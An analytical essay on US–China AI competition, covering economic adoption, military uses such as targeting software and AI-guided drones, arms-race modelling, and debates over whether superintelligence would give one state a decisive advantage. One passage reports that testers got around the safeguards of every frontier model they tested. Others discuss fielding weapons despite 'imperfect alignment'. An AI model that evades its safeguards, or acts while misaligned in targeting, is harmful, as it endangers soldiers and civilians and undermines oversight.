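Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected far less from AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably affect a little under 5 percent of the economy's work, and that the average cost saving on that work would be around 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a rise over the decade of about 0.7 percent in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If he is right and the gain comes evenly, a country that gets AI six months late is behind by about 0.035 percent.

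Since then, AI agents have become much better at programming and more people use them, so both of his inputs now look low. But large gains in writing code have so far led to much smaller gains in finished software. If AI affects 20 percent of work and cuts the cost of that work by 30 percent, the gain is 6 percent over ten years. A six-month delay would then cost a country 0.3 percent, which is a lot of money but far too little to give a rival economic dominance.

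Acemoglu's method adds up savings on existing work, so it can't describe an economy in which AI speeds up research and builds its own successors. Forethought assumes such an economy. They disagree mostly about whether AI will become able to do nearly everything, and today's savings can't show whether it will.

### Ding's case that spread matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies earlier technologies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, drawing on cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. According to Good Authority, which interviewed him about the book, he argues that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on how widely a country spreads them through its economy. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States did more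 to spread machine tools through ordinary manufacturing, and its economy pulled ahead.

Ding distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce advances that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to get them into use across many kinds of production. He calls it a diffusion deficit when a rising power is good at the first and bad at the second. In a passage that the newsletter ChinaTalk quotes, he writes that such a power is less likely to sustain its rise than one would expect from counting its inventions. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses nearly everywhere.

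Suppose a tool raises the output of any firm that uses it by 10 percent. One country gets the tool a year before its rival, but after five years only 20 percent of its firms use it, compared with 60 percent in the rival country. The tool then adds 2 percent to the first country's national output and 6 percent to the rival's. The difference in adoption matters much more than the year's head start.

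Ding's thesis has limits. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that it concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. It also draws on technologies that took decades to spread and didn't improve themselves. If a six-month lead could grow into a factor of six, inventing a technology first would matter more than it did with machine tools. The thesis is also about spread within a country, whereas Forethought worries about copying between countries. A follower may get the leader's technology almost free and still lack the engineers and software to use it.

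Ding thinks China has that problem. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to regulatory obstacles, a shortage of skills and the country's limited adoption of earlier information technology.

### China's bet on adoption

Chinese leaders seem to share Ding's view of what matters. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not trying to reach AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing's policy and limits on Chinese industry have pushed developers to compete on things other than raw capability. A summary by the Mexican university UDLAP lists these as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. If that is right, China is at most partly in a race to AGI with the United States, although Chinese companies may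 have ambitions that their government doesn't.

China's main policy is "AI Plus", which the government announced in August 2025. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Minval's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian version of an article in *Foreign Policy*. It is unclear what the percentages measure. If a household with one smart speaker counts, the target is easy to meet, and meeting it would be little evidence of higher productivity. China has also promised to raise national spending on research and development by an average of at least 7 percent a year until 2030, Fortune (2026) reports.

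China's clearest strength is electricity. According to Wang, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep 15 percent more. He also said that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's.

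Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, disputes how much China's electricity helps it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but less per person, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Her main point is that power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. This argument is convincing for training frontier models but less so for Ding's question, since a country whose industry uses that much power has many factories that might adopt AI.

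But chips limit adoption as well as training, because every user's request takes computing power. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's AI computing capacity, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at sixteen times. China has about four times as many people, so its computing capacity per person is roughly between a thirtieth and a sixty-fifth of the American level. That may be enough for short chatbot questions and small models on production lines, but it would be a severe limit if most office workers wanted agents running all day.

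### Who is ahead in adoption

Many observers believe that China is far ahead in putting AI to use. According to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, China has proven that it can deploy new technology at scale, from robotic arms and machine vision in factories to logistics and care for the elderly. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that use of OpenClaw, free software for running personal AI agents, soared in March 2026, and that Alibaba followed in May with a polished product of its own.

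According to a *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian, the United States leads by a wide margin. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese hospitals and local governments announced they were adopting its model, but many ran it on a standalone machine on site and never connected it to their other software. Small hospitals had no systems to collect the data the model needed, and some still kept records on paper, whereas 95 percent of doctors in the United States use electronic records. Enthusiasm for OpenClaw also soon faded, according to the article, because of security flaws and poor results.

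The article's explanation is that AI spreads most easily through software that businesses already have. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. A small firm that already pays for accounting software gets AI in the next update, while a firm without any has to start from nothing. The article also criticizes AI Plus because officials who follow a central plan may move money from uses that work, such as health care, to vague priorities such as "global cooperation".

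This is good evidence about the conditions for adoption, but it doesn't measure adoption itself, and some of it is old. The cloud ranking the article cites, which puts China in the bottom half of 76 countries, dates from 2022. Surveys of actual use are less one-sided. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a March 2025 McKinsey survey in which 56 percent of respondents in Greater China and 57 percent in North America used AI. A 2025 Microsoft figure puts use at 15.4 percent of working-age people in China and 26.3 percent in the United States.

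In the McKinsey survey, 25 percent of Chinese respondents regularly used AI for work and 31 percent for both work and private purposes. The North American figures were 15 and 42 percent. The two groups apparently don't overlap, since each pair adds up to the region's total, so use at work was almost equal, at 56 percent in China and 57 percent in North America. The North American respondents were just more likely to use AI privately as well. The gap is much larger in Microsoft's figures, possibly because they cover the whole working-age population, including farmers and shop assistants whom a business survey may miss.

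Microsoft's percentages also imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. The number of users affects the size of the market and how much data companies can collect. The adoption rate is a better measure for Ding's test, because productivity depends on how much of the economy uses the technology. The United States was ahead or level on that measure in 2025. Both surveys predate the wave of AI agents in 2026, and neither measures how much users benefited.

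China's best chance of gaining more from AI than the United States is probably in factories. It has far more of them, its government has made them a priority, and American business software gives little advantage on an assembly line. So far the gains there are mostly potential, since very few respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey were scaling up agents in manufacturing. The United States has better models and better ways to spread them, which gives it the advantage if AI is used mainly in offices, but cheap, capable robots could shift the advantage to China.

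Wang used to think China would win in the longer run if it solved its chip shortage, but he has changed his mind. He writes that the gap in computing is still widening, and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. He also points to high unemployment, weak consumption and entrepreneurs who are afraid of their own government. These would slow adoption even if China had plenty of chips, since a company with few customers has little reason to pay for new machines.

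These obstacles have little to do with which country trained the best model first. Most businesses in both countries have barely begun to use existing AI, and they could keep adopting it for years even if nobody released a better model. A government that expects ordinary growth would therefore lose little if a rival reached the next model six months earlier. The delay is frightening only to a government that expects growth to speed up further growth and the leader to find a way to stop others from catching up.

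## Military advantage in war and cyberspace

A company that falls six months behind its competitors can usually catch up, but an army may lose the war before it can. The value of a military improvement also depends mostly on whether the enemy has it too. When competing firms cut their costs, customers keep much of the saving, but when two armies both make their artillery more accurate, more soldiers die and neither army is closer to winning. The main exception is accuracy that spares civilians, which is valuable even if the enemy has it too.

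### Faster decisions

To hit a truck behind the front, an army has to spot it, check that it is hostile, pick a weapon, get approval and fire before the truck drives off. If the truck stops for 20 minutes and these steps take 30, the army is too late. If the steps take 15 minutes, the army can hit the truck. Cutting them further to 5 minutes helps only against trucks that stop for less than 15. The enemy can respond by stopping for only 10 minutes.

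The main American system for speeding up these steps is Maven, which began as a project to analyse drone video. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since turned it into command software that combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. The article also cites reports that an army corps now needs about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war, and that American forces used Maven to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. A Pentagon official described one use of Maven to the New York Times, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. An operator marked a row of trucks on a screen, and within seconds the software proposed a weapon,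 calculated the fuel and ammunition, estimated the cost and drew up a plan of attack.

Whitworth was speaking at Palantir's conference, and his figure includes any recommendations that were wrong. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per target. Human review limits output here as it did for the software developers, but hasty review is more likely to get people killed here than in software development.

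Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was much more modest in November. *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes him as saying of AI-generated targets that "we're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things". He said the military still relies more on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation. He declined to discuss a February strike in Iran in which the United States mistook a girls' school for a military target and killed more than 100 people. Planners had used an AI targeting system, but the government has not released the findings of its investigation, so the public doesn't know whether the software contributed to the mistake.

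### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Ukraine expects to build between eight and ten million drones in 2026. Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says they account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Neither figure measures the effect of AI, since both include drones that people steer by hand.

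AI helps small attack drones most in the last stretch of the flight. A pilot normally steers the drone by radio, but the enemy jams the signal near the target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target from a distance and the software steers the rest of the way, even if the signal fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that this raises the share of drones that hit from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs nearly seven ordinary drones for each hit, but only one or two guided ones. The guidance pays for itself if it costs less than four times as much as the drone. It also cuts training to between half an hour and a day, which is valuable to a country short of soldiers. Manufacturers have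 an interest in high numbers, though, and a hit means landing within a reasonable radius of the target.

Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built. The researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, a change that Breaking Defense (2025) described as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks too high. If half of the drones hit 75 percent of the time and the rest hit 15 percent of the time, the average hit rate is 45 percent, about three times the earlier average. For a twelvefold increase, Ukraine would also have to fly four times as many drones.

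By 2026, AI guidance had spread to weapons with a much longer range. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and AI guided most of the strikes, according to a single defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it, and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. These launches amount to roughly half a percent of Ukraine's drone production over the same period, but they threaten supply trucks that used to be out of reach. An analyst quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) says such drones are pushing Russian logistics farther from the front. No source gives the Hornet's hit rate, and the war is still going on.

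Military AI also has technical limits. A Ukrainian drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. He expected drones controlled through fiber-optic cables to become more common, since these drones can't be jammed and don't need AI. CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack, that swarms of coordinated drones existed only as small experiments, and that no system on the battlefield was fully autonomous. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. That judgment is now somewhat dated, since Trench Art reports that AI guidance spread widely in short-range drones during 2025 and in longer-range ones in 2026, and that it largely solved the problem of jamming.

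### Sorting intelligence

Armies collect far more video, audio and text than their analysts can review. Ukrainian software called Griselda extracts intelligence from intercepted Russian communications and group chats, while another system, Zvook, listens for aircraft. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis. Palantir's software, which Ukraine also uses, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), commanders could otherwise wait hours or days for information from systems that don't share data quickly.

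Software that saves analysts 99 percent of their labour can still be too inaccurate to choose targets, even if it classifies 99 percent of images correctly. Suppose it looks through pictures of a million vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly. It finds 99 of the launchers but also flags about 10,000 harmless vehicles, such as farm trucks and buses. Analysts still have to check every alarm, because only about one in a hundred is real. The software has saved them from checking about 990,000 other pictures, but an army that fired at every alarm would mostly hit harmless vehicles.

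AI can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but the enemy also adapts, so developers have to keep retraining it with new pictures. This gives an advantage to armies at war, which can collect such pictures. Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine opened millions of labelled combat images from thousands of missions to partners who want to train AI. In return for this data, which no peacetime army could produce, Ukraine gets better weapons.

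### Cyber attack and defence

A single flaw in widely used software can open thousands of networks to an attacker. AI that finds such flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps the software's maker fix them first. Which side gains more depends partly on how quickly users install the fixes.

Suppose attackers and a software maker get the same AI on the same day and use it to find a flaw in the maker's software. The maker publishes a repair immediately, but a hospital takes 60 days to install it, so the attackers have 60 days to break in. If the attackers get the AI 30 days before the maker does, they have 90 days. With the same head start, they have at most 37 days if the hospital installs the repair within a week of its release. A government might therefore protect its country better by getting hospitals and power companies to update their software faster than by gaining a month on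 its rivals in AI.

Armed forces publish little about their cyber operations, because a victim who learns how intruders got in can shut them out. One exception is a project that the US government's audit office described in November 2026. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system of AI agents for cyber operations. The system gathers data from many sources into one interface built on a large language model, but the summary doesn't include any results.

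The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has models attack simulated networks. These tests can show whether a model can carry out a long intrusion alone, but not how alert defenders on a real network would respond. The models are also vulnerable to attack, so an army that puts AI into its command software gives its enemy another target. In Antena 3's *Pentagonul vrea 54 de miliarde de dolari pentru drone autonome*, which relays a Guardian report, former institute official Peter Wallich says that testers could get around the safeguards of every frontier system the institute tested one December. He warns that in military use such weaknesses could endanger soldiers and civilians.

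### Horowitz on first movers and fast followers

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asks whether military AI would favour whoever got it first. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improve many weapons but are not weapons themselves. He expects a technology to spread slowly if it is expensive, complex and purely military, like stealth aircraft, and quickly if companies develop it for their own customers. Companies developed railways this way, and every European army could soon use them to move troops.

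He therefore argues that if military AI comes mainly from commercial AI, rivals will copy it quickly and being first will bring little lasting advantage. An early lead could last if the most important military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian counterpart. In either case, he argues, success depends less on having the technology than on reorganising the armed forces around it. For example, Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy thought in terms of battleships and used the planes mainly as spotters, while the American and Japanese navies saw that a carrier could serve as a moving airfield.

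Drone guidance has mostly followed the first path. Ukrainian engineers adapt open-source vision software and train small models that run on cheap chips. Russia has access to similar software and has added autonomous guidance to its Lancet drone, which people originally steered. Ukraine's air force says Russia uses AI to recognise targets and plan routes, according to DSnews.ua. Ukraine uses encryption to try to slow the copying of its software, but this doesn't prevent Russia from writing its own. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks but takes much longer to develop equivalent software.

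Maven is closer to the second path. By early 2026 it had more than 20,000 users and drew on over 150 data sources, many of them secret. A rival could train a model to recognise tanks and still lack comparable satellites, labelled images and staff who know how to use them. Experts quoted by the New York Times believe China has built an equivalent. If so, it had to assemble much of this itself.

The evidence is strongest for Horowitz's point about organisation. The United States had the best AI models, yet Michael admits that it was "caught flat-footed by the drone warfare in Ukraine and Russia". He said the country made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has a stockpile of about 500,000, which is still a small fraction of what Ukraine builds in a year. Ukraine had less money and weaker technology, but it needed drones urgently and had fewer expensive aircraft competing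 with them for funding. Horowitz also foresaw that AI could make large numbers of cheap weapons attractive again. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said "today we need both quality and quantity".

Quick copying doesn't remove the pressure to build military AI. Horowitz expects a security dilemma whether copying is slow or quick. If it is slow, states fear that a rival will get a lead they can't match, and if it is quick, they feel that they have to keep developing the technology just to keep up.

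### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, described this kind of build-up with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries. In the simplest version, where both behave alike:

- yearly change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- yearly change in *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The rate *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constant *g* is a fixed grievance that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons. When both countries have the same amount of arms, *x*, and neither amount is changing, *kx* − *ax* + *g* = 0, so *x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*).

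With *a* = 0.3 and *g* = 10, the resting level is 10/0.1 = 100 if *k* = 0.2, and 10/0.02 = 500 if *k* = 0.28. A 40 percent rise in *k*, which measures how strongly the countries react, therefore makes them five times as heavily armed.

| *k* | Resting level | Level after 10 years, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 63 |
| 0.28 | 500 | 91 |
| 0.3 | None | 100 |

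At *k* = 0.3, the reaction cancels the restraint, and both countries add 10 a year forever. After ten years, this race with no limit has reached only 100, and the one that eventually levels off at 500 has reached 91. An observer could easily mistake either for an ordinary build-up that was about to level off.

Software may raise *k* because it is hard to see. A satellite can photograph a shipyard, but a drone that flies itself can look identical to one that a pilot steers, because the difference is in the software. Horowitz argues that this uncertainty leads countries to assume the worst of their rivals. Suppose a country would react at a rate of 0.2 if it knew its rival's strength, but overestimates that strength by 40 percent to be safe. It then reacts as if *k* were 0.28. If both countries do this, they end up with 500 each instead of 100, although neither has become more hostile. Secrecy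 can also have the opposite effect, since a country can't react to a program it doesn't know about. Secrecy is most dangerous when a country knows that its rival has something but can't tell how good it is.

Cheaper weapons can have the same effect by reducing *a*. A million-dollar missile strains a budget much faster than a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. If *k* stays at 0.2 and *a* falls from 0.3 to 0.22, the resting level again rises to 500.

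There are signs of such reactions. After China displayed drones that could fly into battle alongside fighter jets, the Pentagon concluded that its program was behind and pressed companies to hurry, according to UNIAN's summary. Anduril, a California weapons company, started production three months early. American officials also said that China was developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without people. Officials who want money for drones have a reason to describe China's as impressive. If their estimates are too high, the effect is the same as in the example.

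Richardson's equation treats arms as a single quantity, so it doesn't distinguish drones from programs that detect them, even though only the drones pose much of a threat to neighbours. Its rates are constant, but governments negotiate, run out of money or lose elections. It includes only two countries, but the United States learned about drones largely from a war between two others. It also omits commercial demand, which would drive much of the growth in military AI even without a rival, because companies improve their models to sell them to banks and programmers.

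A country also can't use the equation to work out whether it has enough weapons. If one country stops reacting while the other still reacts at 0.28, the first settles at 33 and the second at 64, instead of 500 each. Both save a lot of money, but the first has about half as many weapons as its rival. Whether that is safe depends on geography, allies and what the rival wants, none of which the model includes.

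### Hegseth's directive and its critics

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He starts seven projects and demands first demonstrations within six months. One project is for drone swarms, and another is for AI agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Officials must rank other AI projects by speed and impact and report every month.

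In the most disputed sentence, Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He doesn't define imperfect alignment or estimate either risk, and the sentence could cover both a chatbot that misreads a request and a drone that picks the wrong target. He lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to the article on SoylentNews, the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found that he had also halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of weapons and closed a center for protecting civilians.

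Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a race needs a finish line and military AI has none, short of conquering or permanently disabling the rival. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors. DeepSeek, for instance, had mastered the method behind OpenAI's o1 four months after the model's release. Leads in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but they attribute this to factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software. They worry most that speed will displace caution, and that commanders under pressure will hand decisions to AI because it is faster.

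Their point about leaks applies better to developing AI than to adopting it. Hegseth mostly wants the military to make faster use of models that companies have already released, and much of the knowledge is already out by then. They also underrate temporary leads. If an army has much better drones for six months of a war, the enemy can't get back the soldiers or territory it lost in those months. But this argument applies more to Ukraine than to a country at peace. If the Pentagon takes another month to test a targeting system, the delay does little harm unless a major war begins in that month, whereas mistakes that testing would have caught can kill people in any strike that uses the system.

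Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as a sign of aggression. Hegseth's stated aim of "dominance" makes this worse, because two countries can both have enough arms to defend themselves but can't both be dominant. If each country keeps adjusting its arms toward a target 10 percent above its rival's, Richardson's *k* is 1.1 times *a*, or 0.33 when *a* is 0.3, and the build-up never levels off. If each wanted only to match 90 percent of the other's arms, the build-up would settle at a level set by their grievances.

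### Armed forces as customers

The Pentagon doesn't build its own frontier models. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a staff platform that uses Google's Gemini, in December 2025. In 2026 it made agreements with seven companies for secret work that includes planning operations and aiming weapons. The Saudi newspaper Okaz lists the companies as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection.

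Armies depend on the commercial race for frontier models in large part because no army could easily pay for them by itself. The American defence budget for 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest 54 times as much in the same year. For 2027, the Pentagon has asked for more than $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone, which is still only about 7 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

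Military demand adds to the commercial race. Hegseth wants the military to use the newest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A company with a better model can therefore win military customers as well as banks and programmers, but may lose them if it delays the release for more testing. Companies also gain experience and data from war. Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded, supplies the Hornet to Ukraine and took part in a demonstration for American marines in July 2026. Palantir and other companies can train their systems on Ukraine's combat data and sell the improved versions elsewhere.

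But buying publicly released models limits how far ahead a military can get. Anyone who can open an account can use a new model on its first day, up to a month before the Pentagon's deadline. Anthropic has said that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models as training data for their own. The Pentagon can still gain an advantage from secret data, better integration and versions that the public can't buy. Michael estimates that China is six months to a year behind the United States in AI, but that lead gives the United States a military advantage only if its forces can put each new model to use before China catches up.

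Commercial suppliers can also refuse the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth's directive requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated, according to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*. In November the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic and using models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Michael said that it hadn't been hard to stop using Anthropic's models. He had reason to say so during a dispute, but with three competitors willing to sell, the Pentagon can probably manage without any one supplier.

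## Whether superintelligence would give one state a decisive lead

AI-guided drones help Ukraine hit more trucks, but they haven't let it defeat Russia. The strongest motive for racing is the belief that superintelligence, by contrast, would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines this as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

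Bostrom's standard for a decisive advantage is very high. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still took control of Eastern Europe. A state could make a fortune from a lead in AI, or even win a war with it, without meeting Bostrom's standard.

### Aschenbrenner's case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects AI to take over AI research and improve until there are billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientist. They would then work on weapons and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a state with a slight head start would soon have far better weapons than its rival, and could use them to disable the rival's nuclear forces.

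Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage superintelligence could give a state to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

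He wants democracies to have this lead because a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever. Rebellions and coups succeed when soldiers refuse orders, but robots would always obey. He thinks China could catch up by building more power stations than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because each side would fear that the other was about to break it. He also thinks a large American lead would make the technology safer. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to check its systems, but with a two-month lead it would have to rush.

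### How many years of progress a lead is worth

If a century of progress took place in a decade, ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20- to 30-year gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. But if Emil Michael is right that China is six months to a year behind, the American lead would equal only five to ten years of normal progress. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times as fast as normal.

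Nobody has measured how much superintelligence would speed up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey shows that many researchers take such a speed-up seriously, but they were guessing about machines that didn't exist. In software, where AI has helped most so far, much of the extra speed in writing code has been lost before the product reaches users.

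Even a perfect weapon design is no use until factories have built the weapon and an army has learned to fight with it. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed this up, but those factories would also take time to build. Hacking is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to be decisive, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences, before being widely deployed, might shut down a rival's armed forces this way.

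Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the leap would have to be sudden to give one state a decisive lead. If a state pulled ahead gradually, its rivals would notice and could copy the technology or interfere before the lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on AI research speeding itself up within months.

### Fearon on nuclear weapons

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that even a sudden leap in AI would give one state a decisive lead. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now North Korea, which has a tiny economy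 and a population 7 percent the size of the United States', can deter an invasion as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Fearon argues that this would still be true if an AI boom made the United States ten times richer.

To dominate a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or intercept every one that was launched. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, drones the size of mice would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

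If the rival has 60 submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all 60 is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. At 90 percent each, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 1 in 560. At 99.9 percent each, it rises to 94 percent, which still leaves a 1 in 17 chance that something survives to destroy a city. Fearon points out that nobody could test such an attack in advance, so he doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds.

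The defender can also make the attack harder. It can build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. The defender can respond to missile defences with missiles that change course unpredictably, or with weapons that don't fly. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

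Fearon's argument is weakest on timing, and he accepts that defenders would need time to adjust. A navy needs years to build a submarine, but the leap Aschenbrenner fears would take months. Decoys and disconnected networks are quicker to set up, but a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may be too late even for those. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people who order a launch, though he considers this fanciful.

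Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't support racing because, as Fearon says, if a machine could do anything, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

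His argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons, and only where they would risk nuclear war. He accepts that better targeting could help an army seize disputed territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan do in Nagorno-Karabakh, and could help China in an attack on Taiwan. The leader in AI might therefore win wars it would otherwise have lost, even without a decisive strategic advantage.

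### How long a lead would survive spies

The knowledge behind a lead in AI is unusually easy to steal. A model's weights, the numbers its developer sets during training, fit in a file, and a spy who copies that file gets the model without repeating the research. Aschenbrenner himself warns that, unless American companies greatly improve their security, China could steal an automated AI researcher and use it to improve its own AI rapidly, with fewer precautions. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND volume that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb program, leaked to the Soviet Union.

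But a stolen model needs chips to run on. If the United States has seven times China's computing capacity, the lower of the estimates mentioned earlier, it can run seven automated researchers for every one China runs. The original also keeps improving after the theft, so a state that steals it only once will soon have an outdated copy, particularly if research is speeding up. Espionage would therefore shorten a lead based on better ideas much more than one based on more computers.

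### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND volume that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, while states can't tell how much progress their rivals have made. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants to shorten the equivalent period for AI. She also thinks AGI could help prevent wars by forecasting their consequences. For example, before a government ordered a blockade, a system could simulate how the other side would interpret it and how the crisis might spread.

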